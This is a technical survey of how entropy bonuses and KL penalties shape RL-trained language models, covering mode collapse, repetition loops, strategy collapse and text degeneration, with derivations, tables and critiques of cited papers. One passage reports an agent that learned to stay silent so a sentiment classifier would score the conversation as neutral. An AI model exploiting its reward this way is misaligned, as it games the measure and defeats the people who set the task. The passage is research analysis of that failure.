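Suppose there are N possible responses, and let u be the policy that makes them all equally likely. Then:

H(π) = ln N − KL(π ‖ u)

Since ln N is a constant, an entropy bonus of strength α acts as a KL penalty with u as the reference model. The optimum follows from the earlier formula:

π(y) ∝ exp(R(y)/α)

The policy is as sensitive to small reward differences as before. A gap of 0.1 at α = 0.001 again gives odds of e^100. But responses with equal rewards are now equally likely, however odd they are.

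That matters because almost all possible texts are gibberish. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about e^1082 texts of 100 tokens. If one in e^500 of them earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the optimal policy earns the reward only half the time with α = 0.002 and practically never with α = 0.01. A KL penalty avoids this because the reference model already gives gibberish very little probability.

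The pull toward gibberish also affects each token choice. Choosing evenly among five sensible next words gives an entropy of 1.6 nats, compared with 10.8 for the whole vocabulary. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training with an entropy bonus could make the next-token distribution nearly uniform, with meaningless tokens near the top.

With both terms in the objective, GX-Chen and colleagues derive:

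π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+α)) · exp( R(y)/(β+α) )

If the entropy bonus and the KL penalty have equal weights (α = β), the exponent on the reference probability is one half. Two correct answers with a probability ratio of 15 to 1 under the reference model then end up at about 3.9 to 1. An entropy bonus can therefore make rare correct answers more likely relative to common ones, which a KL penalty alone never does, but it flattens the reference model's preference for sensible text by the same amount.

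### What a loop costs under a KL penalty

A policy can do something very abnormal while keeping a low KL divergence from its reference model, even though a KL penalty is usually described as keeping the policy close to normal text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show how in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a large open model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference model. The reward was a sentiment classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were, and the total KL for each 256-token conversation had a hard limit.

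With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. Empty turns from the teacher led to empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral. The agent used most of the limit in the first few turns. After that, the reference model would have continued the pattern of silence anyway. Agents with a limit of 10 nats couldn't force the silence, but they used nearly all of their limit moving toward it. In longer conversations with the same limit, empty turns were at least as common.

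The same accounting gives a price for a repetition loop. Suppose the reference model enters some loop with probability 0.001 and then continues it with probability 0.999 per token. A policy that always enters the loop and stays for 1,000 tokens has a KL divergence of:

−ln 0.001 − 1,000 · ln 0.999 ≈ 6.9 + 1.0 = 7.9 nats

At β = 0.001, that reduces reward by 0.0079, and 87% of the reduction comes from entering the loop. Another 1,000 tokens of the loop would add only 0.001 to the penalty. The penalty for memorizing an ordinary text is much larger. If the reference model gives each token of a 1,000-token essay an average log probability of −0.5, a policy that always writes that essay has a KL divergence of 500 nats from the reference model, which reduces its reward by 0.5. A loop therefore carries about the smallest penalty of any long text a policy could collapse onto.

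The assumed per-token probability of 0.999 corresponds to log-odds of 6.9, within the range of 6 to 18 that Chen and Wang measured for the median token after 200 copies. If every token in the loop matched the median, 1,000 more tokens would add about 2.5 nats of negative log-probability with Llama-3.2-3B as the reference model and 0.00002 with Gemma-2-9B. Tokens in the early copies add more because the probability of repeating is still lower.

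A small KL penalty for looping doesn't by itself make the optimal policy loop more often. If looped responses earn the same reward as all others, the optimum leaves them at their reference probability, which is 0.04% in this example. But if they earn 0.01 more, the optimum at β = 0.001 multiplies their odds by e^10, and 89% of responses loop.

A policy can also collapse without looping and incur only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers rewards for agreeing with the majority of the policy's own sampled answers. The final answer is only a few tokens long, so a policy can give the same answer every time and incur a KL penalty on those tokens alone, while its reasoning stays as varied as before. In the training runs in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), a KL penalty did not prevent collapse under an intrinsic reward based on token entropy,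 which suggests that the penalty is weak protection in practice too.

### Sums and averages

All the formulas so far use totals over a whole response. By the chain rule, sequence entropy is the expected sum of the per-token entropies along a response. Many implementations average over tokens instead, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that this average is a different quantity from sequence entropy.

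If every response has L tokens, an entropy bonus of strength α averaged over tokens is equivalent to a summed bonus of strength α/L. For 1,000-token responses, an averaged bonus of strength 0.01 is therefore as weak as a summed bonus of strength 0.00001, and the optimal policy is correspondingly narrow.

The two versions also treat loops differently when response lengths vary. For example, suppose a 200-token response with 0.5 nats of entropy per token continues into a 1,000-token loop. If each looped token has probability 0.999 and one other token has the remaining 0.001, the entropy is 0.0079 nats per looped token.

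| | Without the loop | With the loop |
|---|---|---|
| Summed entropy | 100 nats | 107.9 nats |
| Average entropy | 0.5 nats | 0.09 nats |

A summed bonus slightly favors adding the loop, because any extra token with some uncertainty adds to the total. An averaged bonus discourages it. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) describes GRPO-S, a method that gives correct responses extra reward in proportion to their average token entropy. Under that rule, the looped response would get 18% of the unlooped response's bonus.

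Averaging has the opposite effect on a KL penalty. The loop with a total KL of 7.9 nats averages 0.07 nats per token if it stops after 100 tokens and 0.008 if it runs for 1,000. A longer loop therefore gets a smaller penalty, because most of the KL comes from entering the loop and later tokens add little. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track total KL for a similar reason. *Distill Where the Student Goes* (2026) points out that a summed penalty grows with length, so it can push the policy toward short responses.

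### When the policy can't represent the optimum

The optimum π* is a distribution over whole responses, and a real model may be unable to produce it. Dymetman illustrates this with a model small enough to compute exactly. It generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. The reference model conditions on all earlier tokens and generates a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained policy conditions only on the previous token, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first.

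| β | Sequence entropy (nats) | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered model has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. The policy can't reach it, but it can always be accurate by copying the previous token, which produces a short repetition loop. As β shrinks, accuracy outweighs the rest of the objective and the policy moves toward such loops.

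The textbook warning about reverse KL applies here because the policy is too simple to match its target. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowness of trained reasoning models to reverse KL, and Dymetman agrees that it drives collapse when the policy is limited. Dymetman suggests instead minimizing the forward divergence from the filtered model, which penalizes a policy for missing right answers. In the toy example, the policy that minimizes this divergence keeps its variety but is right only 39% of the time.

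The limit on the policy explains only part of the collapse. To be right every time, this policy must tie each middle token to one first token and one last token, so it can produce at most three of the nine right sequences. But it could produce all three by always copying while varying the first token, which is as accurate as always writing 000 and has a smaller KL penalty, so it scores better at every β above zero. Gradient ascent didn't find this solution at small β. Dymetman also tried a policy that can represent the filtered model exactly, and it collapsed too when training started from the reference model with a small β. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, so the path that training takes can make a policy much narrower than the one that maximizes its objective.

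## Theory: why training moves to a low-entropy policy and stays there

With a right-or-wrong reward, every mix of right answers scores equally well, so the objective can't explain why a trained policy settles on one right answer. The updates might explain it, because a policy learns from its own samples and so trains more often on the answers it is already more likely to produce.

### How a common answer pulls ahead

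*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* studies this effect in a policy that makes a single choice. Each outcome i has its own score z_i, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p_i. Training follows the exact gradient of the average reward in continuous time (a "gradient flow"), so there is no sampling noise and no outcome goes unexplored.

Raising z_i raises p_i at the expense of every other outcome. Adding up the effects on the average reward r̄ gives:

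dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄) = p_i a_i

Here a_i is the outcome's advantage. In a softmax, ln(p_i/p_j) equals z_i − z_j, so:

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

The factor p_i appears because the policy samples outcome i with probability p_i. Two outcomes with the same advantage therefore get different updates if one is more common.

Suppose two right answers have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, and a wrong answer has probability 0.5. Right answers earn 1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.5. The log-ratio of the two right answers' probabilities grows at 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05 per unit of time, although both answers earn the same reward.

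### Is the collapse inevitable?

The paper argues that this lead reinforces itself, so that the log-ratio grows at least linearly, the ratio grows exponentially, and the policy ends up with one outcome regardless of exploration or regularization. The equation is correct, but the conclusion assumes that the advantage stays constant. The following check is our own.

Let q be the probability of a wrong answer. The average reward is 1 − q, so a right answer has an advantage of q, and:

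d/dt ln(p₁/p₂) = q (p₁ − p₂)

The lead grows only while the policy still gives wrong answers, and these become rarer as training continues. Once one right answer dominates, the probability of a wrong answer, q, shrinks at a rate of about 2q², so q is roughly 1/(2t) at time t. The log-ratio then grows at a rate of about 1/(2t), so it increases logarithmically with time, and the ratio itself grows like the square root of time.

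We can also compute the whole path, because the sum of the scores and the quantity exp(−z₂) − exp(−z₁) both stay constant along it:

| Wrong answers | Time | Odds between the right answers | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.03 |
| 10% | 9 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 66 | 4.8 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.1% | 560 | 13 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.01% | 5,200 | 38 to 1 | 0.12 |

Exponential growth at the initial rate would have reached 40 to 1 by time 66. The policy does eventually approach a single answer, but each tripling of the odds takes about ten times as long as the one before. GRPO's division by the standard deviation speeds this up without changing the path the policy takes. With large groups, the odds then grow roughly in proportion to time, which is still slower than exponential growth.

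A different optimizer removes the effect altogether. Natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, not its scores. This cancels the factor p_i, leaving dz_i/dt = a_i and:

d/dt ln(p_i/p_j) = r_i − r_j

The two right answers now stay at 1.5 to 1 forever, and the entropy levels off at 0.67 nats. The paper's abstract states this second law, in which the log-ratio changes in proportion to the reward difference, but the theorem proves the first. Under the second law, the odds between two answers change only if their rewards differ, and then they change exponentially. A reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the better answer by e every 10 units of time.

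So collapse between equally good answers depends on both the optimizer and the objective, since a KL penalty pulls the policy toward the reference model's ratio of those answers. Language models don't follow either law exactly, because their responses share weights, their optimizers usually rescale each weight's update, and finite batches add random drift.

### Dividing the reward by the probability

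The paper's remedy, dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, is called inverse probability scaling. Training treats that probability as a constant when it computes the gradient. The scores then follow:

dz_i/dt = r_i − p_i Σ r_k

In the example, the scores of the right answers now rise at 0.4 and 0.6, so the rarer one catches up. The log-ratio shrinks at 0.2 instead of growing at 0.05. The paper proves that the flow always ends with probabilities proportional to the rewards. The proof uses a quantity that falls throughout the flow and equals, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence from this target to the policy, so the method in effect trains the policy to imitate the target.

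That target suits tasks where bad outcomes get zero reward. If one outcome has a reward of 1 and a thousand mediocre ones have a reward of 0.1 each, the best outcome gets a probability of only 1%.

The method estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the sampled group. If three of eight samples give right answer A, one gives right answer B and four are wrong, the scaled rewards are 2.67 for each A, 8 for B and 0 for the rest. After subtracting the mean of 2, each A has an advantage of 0.67 and B has 6. Ordinary group scoring would have given all four correct samples the same advantage, so A's total would have been three times B's. A floor on the estimated frequency keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

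One experiment trained Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles with several valid solutions, such as finding the causal graphs that fit a set of observations. These are the shares of valid solutions that each trained model found, with FlowRL as another method that aims for reward-proportional sampling:

| | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
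| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, but 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and frequency floor. With groups of four, the figure was 17.6%, barely above GRPO. In a drug-design task with 10,000 reward evaluations, the method found 1,580 molecules above a strict threshold, compared with 418 for the standard method.

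A small grid experiment is closer to the theory. Two end points earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus soon reached the end point with 35 paths almost every time. With inverse probability scaling, the policy continued to reach both end points, but still settled on a few paths to each.

The method requires someone to define when two responses count as the same outcome, which is easy for a causal graph and hard for a story. It also can't bring back an outcome that no longer appears in the samples. If all eight responses give answer A, they all get the same scaled reward, so there is no update.

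### What makes entropy fall

The gradient-flow equation follows a pair of outcomes. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, follow the entropy itself. Suppose an update changes the score of each possible next token a by Δz_a. The derivative of the entropy with respect to that score is −π(a)(ln π(a) + H). Multiplying by the score changes and adding up gives a covariance:

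ΔH ≈ −Cov( ln π(a), Δz_a )

Tokens enter the covariance in proportion to their probability. Entropy falls when an update mostly raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. Plain policy gradient, with learning rate η, changes a score by η·π(a)·A(a), and natural gradient changes it by η·A(a). The two formulas are:

policy gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π(a), π(a)·A(a) )

natural gradient: ΔH ≈ −η Cov( ln π(a), A(a) )

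In the three-answer example, entropy first rises at 0.06 nats per unit of time, because the most common answer is wrong and suppressing it flattens the distribution. By the time only 10% of answers are wrong, the covariance has changed sign and entropy is falling at 0.025 nats per unit of time. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training on mathematics and was larger on easier problems. They interpret this as showing that the model's confidence was a good guide to which responses were right. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) also conclude in *Entropy-preserving reinforcement learning* that many policy gradient algorithms naturally reduce entropy.

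The derivation makes three approximations. It assumes that each token in each context has its own independent score, whereas a real model's weights affect many contexts at once. It assumes that the step is small enough to ignore second-order effects. It also holds the mix of contexts fixed, although changing an early token changes which contexts come later.

Cui and colleagues tested the policy-gradient formula on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action and dividing its log probability by its length, which departs further from the theorem. The curves for covariance and entropy loss had similar shapes. The abstract's claim that the two "matched exactly" is too strong for a comparison of trends.

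Later tests of the theory disagree. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared successive checkpoints in 11 training runs, and a covariance approximation predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases. The median error in the predicted size of the change was 12.7%. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found only weak correlations during training, and suggests that the theory's assumption of plain stochastic gradient descent may be the cause.

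Cancellation between tokens may also play a part. In the first training step that Cui and colleagues measured, the average contribution per token was 0.003, while the top 2% of tokens averaged 1.385. Those tokens add 0.028 to the overall average, about nine times the net figure, so the other tokens must cancel most of that. A remainder that small is hard to estimate accurately from a single batch, and averaging over the many updates between two checkpoints should reduce the error.

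The formula also leaves out clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that an earlier estimate of the one-step change in entropy implies that entropy stays constant, but entropy changed in the paper's training runs with clipping. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers an explanation by proving that, under random rewards and some further conditions, the lower clipping limit raises entropy and the upper limit reduces it. Entropy can therefore fall even when the reward carries no information about which responses are better.

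### Exchanging entropy for reward

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve to accuracy R on held-out problems and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(H) is roughly the number of next tokens the policy is choosing among, accuracy rises linearly under the equation as that number falls. A drop from 0.6 to 0.1 nats lowers exp(H) from 1.82 to 1.11 and yields 87% of the accuracy gain available between 0.6 nats and zero. At zero entropy, accuracy reaches a ceiling of b − a.

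The evidence comes from 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and code without a KL penalty or entropy bonus. Two constants were enough to fit more than 200 data points per run. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points on mathematics and 1.2 on code.

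This is an impressive fit, but it describes runs of one kind. Lowering the sampling temperature to zero also removes all the entropy, and we wouldn't expect it to produce the accuracy gains of a full training run. Our three-answer example doesn't follow the law either. Entropy and accuracy rise together at first, and at 99% accuracy the entropy is 0.51 nats under plain gradient flow but 0.72 under natural gradient. So the amount of entropy a policy loses in reaching a given accuracy depends on how it is trained.

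*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) derives the same form of equation, but assumes that the target policy is always right and that the learning rate shrinks on a particular exponential schedule. Cui and colleagues caution that the pattern may not be universal, since other models and training on off-policy data have shown different patterns. They also reached higher accuracy with two methods that restrain high-covariance tokens to keep entropy up. The ceiling b − a is therefore a forecast for an unmodified run, not a limit on what the model can learn.

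### Why a narrow policy stays narrow

Suppose training has concentrated a policy on one response, and an alternative has a probability of 0.0001. With eight samples per group, the alternative appears in about one group in 1,250. In the other groups, all eight responses are identical, so every advantage is zero.

Even when responses vary, those outside the sample get no reward. In a softmax, an update on a sampled response with advantage A changes the score of every unsampled response by −η·A·p, where η is the learning rate and p is the unsampled response's probability. The unsampled scores therefore fall a little if the sampled response did well and rise if it did badly, with the most likely responses gaining most regardless of quality. The score of a response with a probability of 0.0001 hardly changes in either case. In a real model, shared weights can also move its score in the same direction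 as those of similar responses.

Low entropy weakens updates in general. For a single softmax choice, the gradient of the sampled option's log probability has an average squared length of 1 − Σp², which can't exceed the entropy. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a similar earlier result that entropy limits the size of the policy gradient when nothing controls entropy. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Li, 2025) describes this as self-regulation, in which the policy's confidence determines how strongly it learns.

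Rare samples are the exception because they produce large gradients. If a policy chooses between two options with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, sampling the rare one produces a gradient about 99 times as long as sampling the common one. GRPO can amplify this further. When seven of eight responses earn the same reward and one earns more, dividing by the standard deviation gives that one an advantage of +2.65, however small the difference. A single rare sample with a higher reward can therefore shift a narrow policy noticeably, but it may take a very long time to appear.

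This matters most when the policy has settled on the wrong response. Suppose an alternative would earn Δ more and has a small probability ε. With only these two options, the gradient flow gives:

d/dt ln( ε/(1 − ε) ) = 2ε(1 − ε)Δ

The better response always gains probability, so the narrow policy isn't strictly stable. But for Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.0001, the two responses take about 50,000 units of time to become equally likely, compared with 92 under natural gradient. A training run could easily end long before the policy left the inferior response, so the narrow policy would look like an attractor.

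An entropy bonus of strength α pushes rare options back up. Now let the alternative earn Δ less than the dominant response:

d/dt ln( ε/(1 − ε) ) = 2ε(1 − ε) · [ α ln( (1 − ε)/ε ) − Δ ]

The bracket compares the bonus with the reward gap. The alternative recovers only if:

ε < 1 / (1 + exp(Δ/α)) ≈ exp(−Δ/α)

With Δ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, that threshold is 0.000045. Training keeps lowering the alternative's probability as long as it is above the threshold. The bonus prevents the probability from reaching zero, but at the threshold only about one in 2,800 groups of eight would include the alternative.

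Below the threshold, recovery is slow because the force is still multiplied by ε. If the alternative's probability has fallen to one in a million, its log-odds rise by 0.00000008 per unit of time, whereas the two right answers separated at a rate of 0.05. Many training programs compute the entropy over the whole vocabulary, so the rare token doesn't have to be sampled, but the force is still multiplied by its probability. An entropy bonus is therefore much better at keeping a policy broad than at restoring one that has narrowed.

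An equally good alternative also regains probability slowly. With Δ = 0, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.0001, its log-odds rise by only 0.00002 per unit of time.

### Does losing strategies make accuracy fall?

The narrowing described so far reduces variety but not accuracy. Huang, Xu and Li (2026) argue in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that it eventually causes accuracy to collapse.

The analysis starts by grouping responses into strategies. It takes the gradient of each response's log probability with respect to the weights. The dot product of two gradients measures how much an update on one response raises or lowers the probability of the other. Two responses belong to the same strategy if they raise each other's probability and if they affect, and are affected by, all other responses in nearly the same way. For Qwen2.5-7B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, these groups largely matched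 recognizable solution methods, such as algebra or geometry.

Three theorems follow:

- If accuracy stays strictly between 0 and 1, training with GRPO or either of two variants, DAPO and GSPO, soon puts nearly all the probability for a given problem on one strategy, with high probability. The learning rate η must be much smaller than the clipping limit, and 1/η must lie far above the response length but far below its cube.
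- On N test problems, a policy with accuracy P needs at least about m · N^(P − γ) usable strategies, up to an unstated constant. Here m is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, and γ is the chance that a response to one problem gives another problem's answer. The theorem requires γ to be small and every strategy to start with a reasonable share of the probability.
- A penalty based on KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) can't prevent concentration if the reward gap between the best two strategies is large enough compared with the penalty's strength.

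The third result again shows that the penalized optimum is sensitive to small reward gaps, and it doesn't cover strategies with equal rewards. The claim about accuracy rests on the other two results. Accuracy must fall because training leaves only one strategy, while nontrivial accuracy requires many.

Neither step is secure. The proof of the first theorem assumes that any two strategies have different average advantages, on the grounds that exact ties have probability zero. But with GRPO and a right-or-wrong reward, two strategies that always reach the right answer have the same advantage unless clipping changes it. The proof therefore doesn't show that training picks one of them, and this is the case that matters most for useful variety.

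The proof also treats advantages as fixed while the shares of the strategies change, on the grounds that few responses cross a clipping limit at each step. But advantages are measured relative to the average reward, which changes as soon as the shares do. In the three-answer example, this same effect made the advantage fade and turned exponential separation into slow separation. The proof's time estimate is also hard to reconcile with the paper's own runs, which collapse late in training. The estimate is on the order of 1/(ηL²) steps for responses of L tokens, which is 0.06 steps for a learning rate η of 10^−6 and 4,000 tokens.

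The argument that concentration lowers accuracy is even weaker. The definition of a strategy applies to responses to one problem. If strategies for different problems count separately, 1,000 problems with one strategy each have 1,000 strategies. With m = 4 and 60% accuracy, the second theorem requires about 250, multiplied by an unstated constant, so having one strategy per problem doesn't contradict it. A policy that solves 800 of 1,000 problems, always using the same method for each, has 80% accuracy and no variety.

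Huang and colleagues also argue from entropy that the regime they assume, in which accuracy is strictly between 0 and 1, must break down. Reducing m strategies to one removes about ln m nats of entropy, which is a larger change than their approximation allows. But this could just mean that the approximation stops being valid. Even if training does leave that regime, the resulting policy could be one that is always right.

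The experiments give better reasons to take the idea seriously. On the 2026 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy eventually fell sharply under all five recipes tested, which were GRPO, DAPO, GSPO, and GRPO with either penalty. This happened with both Qwen and Phi models. The paper also tracks a warning index, the Mirrored Entanglement Index, over the G responses in a group:

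MEI = ‖Σ v_i‖² / Σ ‖v_i‖²

Each v_i is the gradient of a response's log probability with respect to the model's output scores. The index is 1 if the gradients are unrelated and G if they are identical. For a single choice with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, 85% of groups of 16 contain only the common option, and each of those groups has an index of 16. Huang and colleagues set the warning threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal for models not trained on reward. In a GRPO run, the index crossed this threshold early, well before its final surge and the fall in accuracy.

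The alarm detects similar gradients, which aren't always harmful. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, was an exception to the accuracy collapse. According to the paper, γ is close to 1 when problems share the same few answers, so the theorem doesn't apply and concentration can be harmless.

Their remedy, Mesh Learning, intervenes on strategies directly. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes four short method suggestions for each training problem, and the policy samples responses under each. A penalty then compares how much the correct responses for each method have gained in log probability since the start of training. It holds back the methods that have gained most and helps those that have gained least, without opposing a gain they all share. The suggestions aren't needed after training. For Qwen3-4B, the average accuracies over four attempts were:

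| | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.3% | 21.6% | 62.5% | 13.7% |
| Best of the five recipes | 43.3% | 43.3% | 84.3% | 45.8% |
| Best recipe with suggestions only | 43.3% | 41.4% | 85.3% | 43.7% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 48.3% | 86.8% | 47.9% |

The third row is a control showing that the suggestions alone do little and that the balancing penalty matters. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the largest gain is 16 more right answers out of 120. On a Phi model, Mesh Learning also scored 11.5 points higher on GPQA than the better of two recipes, although the theory doesn't predict an accuracy collapse there. Balancing the methods may therefore help by improving exploration in general as well as by preventing a collapse.

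A loss of strategies could still cause an accuracy collapse in a way that the theorems don't establish. The policy uses the same weights for every problem, so a method that succeeds on many problems could replace better methods on problems where it fails, which would be a form of template collapse. Those failures would get negative advantages only while the policy still sampled some right answers to the same problems. Once every response in a group was wrong, the reward could no longer correct the policy on that problem.

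## Experiments on repetition without reward optimization

The locking theory assumes that a phrase becomes more likely each time it is repeated. Researchers first saw this in models trained only to predict text, without reward. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 Large continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens each. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with at least three copies of the same phrase. Greedy decoding produced repetitive continuations 73.66% of the time, compared with 0.22% for pure sampling and 0.28% for human text. For the vast majority of phrases they tested, including random ones, the phrase's probability rose with each repetition.

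In the same year, Welleck and colleagues proposed unlikelihood training, which penalizes a model for giving probability to tokens that have already appeared. A stronger version also applies the penalty to the model's own continuations.

### One earlier copy is usually enough

In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how much a token's probability rises as its sentence is repeated. They trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, then fed it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens, each repeated 100 times. They compared each token's probability in every later copy with its probability in the first.

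A single earlier copy of a sentence made more than 90% of its tokens more likely, whichever source the sentence came from. The average token probability rose with further copies, then leveled off. Sentences with a higher initial probability rose faster and leveled off higher. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output. In the human-written training corpus, only 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

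Xu and colleagues' remedy, DITTO, trains the model on artificially repeated sentences with this loss for each token:

loss = −ln( 1 − |P_n − λ · P_(n−1)| )

P_n is the token's probability in the nth copy, and training treats P_(n−1) as a constant. With λ = 0.5, a token that has probability 0.4 in one copy should have 0.2 in the next and 0.1 in the one after. Results on Wikipedia text under greedy decoding were:

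| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Repeated sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.2% | 14.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 28.3% | 7.4% |
| Unlikelihood, also on the model's own continuations | 7.6% | 0.05% |
| DITTO | 22.0% | 2.9% |
| Human text | 1.1% | 0.01% |

The stronger unlikelihood method produced the least repetition, but its model still showed self-reinforcement when Xu and colleagues fed it repeated sentences. DITTO reversed self-reinforcement, so that probabilities fell with each copy of a sentence, but its output contained nearly three times as many repeated phrases as the unlikelihood model's. So how often a model starts repeating itself and how well it stops can improve independently.

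Raters still preferred DITTO's text to the stronger unlikelihood model's 65% of the time, partly because that model often strayed from the prompt. DITTO's protection depends on the length of its training examples. When these contained only 150 tokens, the probabilities began to rise again in longer texts.

### Is the cause in the data or the network?

For *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues sorted the text in each of five collections by how often word pairs repeated, split each collection into six equal parts, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. In every collection, models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive output. The models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text.

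The second experiment used all the text, because sorting by repetition may also sort by type of document. It tested repetition dropout, which randomly hides repeated phrases from the model's attention during training so that the model can't rely on an earlier copy to predict a later one. On Wikipedia text, this cut repeated four-token sequences in greedy output from 32.6% to 2.1%, while hiding the same number of random tokens cut them only to 22.7%. But perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 22.0 to 28.3. Models learn something useful from repetition in the training text, most clearly about words tied to a text's subject, which writers naturally reuse.

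The effect also showed up in a larger model. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters repeated 47.8% of its word pairs. Fine-tuning it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with little repetition, lowered this to 15.1%, while fine-tuning on instructions built from Wikipedia raised it to 54.1%.

Li and colleagues go further and argue that other remedies work because they, too, penalize repetition in the training data. The evidence for this is mixed. ScaleGrad, a method that adjusts gradients to favor words not yet used, lowered the share of repeated four-token sequences from 32.6% to 4.4%. Applying it only to repeated words kept 91% of that improvement, but applying it to an equally large random set of earlier words kept 77%. Li and colleagues also found a much smaller benefit from DITTO than Xu and colleagues did, a drop from 32.6% to 28.3%.

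The dropout result doesn't rule out an explanation based on the network either. Hiding earlier copies keeps the model from learning to copy them, so the mechanism that sustains loops may never develop properly. Loops could therefore depend on both the repetition in the data and how the network learns from it.

To look for the network's contribution to repetition, Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models, starting each from 96 random pairs of tokens. At each step, the model received only the last two tokens and added its most likely next token. A fixed point is a token that the model, once it reaches it, repeats forever. Eight models were "funnels", meaning that at least 30% of the starts ended at a fixed point and at least 30% ended at the same token.

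Several of the models had learned from the same corpus, the Pile, and were of similar size:

| Model | Starts that ended at a fixed point |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 5% |
| RWKV-4-169M | 0% |
| Mamba-130M | 0% |

The differences persisted at other model sizes. The share was 37% to 80% for Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, and at most 5% for GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion. Both are transformers, so the type of architecture doesn't explain the difference. Like Pythia, the larger GPT-Neo models arrived at a line break more often than at any other token, but they didn't stay there.

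Corpus and size alone therefore don't determine whether a model has a dominant fixed point. The models also differed in tokenizers, training schedules and other choices, so the census can't show what does. Pythia was the only funnel among the families trained on the Pile. A comparison with a Pythia model trained on a deduplicated Pile found little change (46% against 43%), but that model saw much of its smaller corpus twice, which reintroduced some repetition.

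The two-token window is a bigger problem. When Vera Zúñiga widened it to 16 tokens in a companion study, fixed points vanished in four of six models. Adding nine tokens of text in front could also change a model's class. Models without fixed points still loop in this setup, because greedy decoding with a fixed window must eventually enter a cycle, even if the cycle spans several tokens. The census is evidence against the claim that the corpus alone determines the outcome, but we can infer little from it about loops in long responses.

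### What happens inside the model

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, found signs that the same loop can have different causes. They gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of 16,000 human-written sentences and decoded greedily. About 82% of the continuations ended in a loop. For each loop, they wrote a second prompt containing just two copies of the looped passage, and this prompt produced the same output.

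The model was confident in the loop from the first cycle after the natural text, but after the bare copies its confidence started low and rose sharply at about the second cycle. The two conditions also involved different attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens. Two heads favored the loop in both conditions, but in natural loops they became fully active only after two cycles. Another head favored it only after natural text, and a fourth only after bare copies. One possible explanation is that something other than copying starts a natural loop, and copying takes over once there is enough to copy.

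Under top-p sampling, loops from bare copies mostly continued word for word when the context held several copies, while natural loops often changed into a different loop.

Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that had led to loops, so selection explains some of the early confidence. They also didn't switch off any attention heads, so it is unclear whether the active heads cause the loop. Xu and colleagues, like Chen and Wang, measured self-reinforcement on sentences repeated by hand. This resembles the bare-copy condition, so their curves may understate how confident a model is at the start of a loop it entered on its own.

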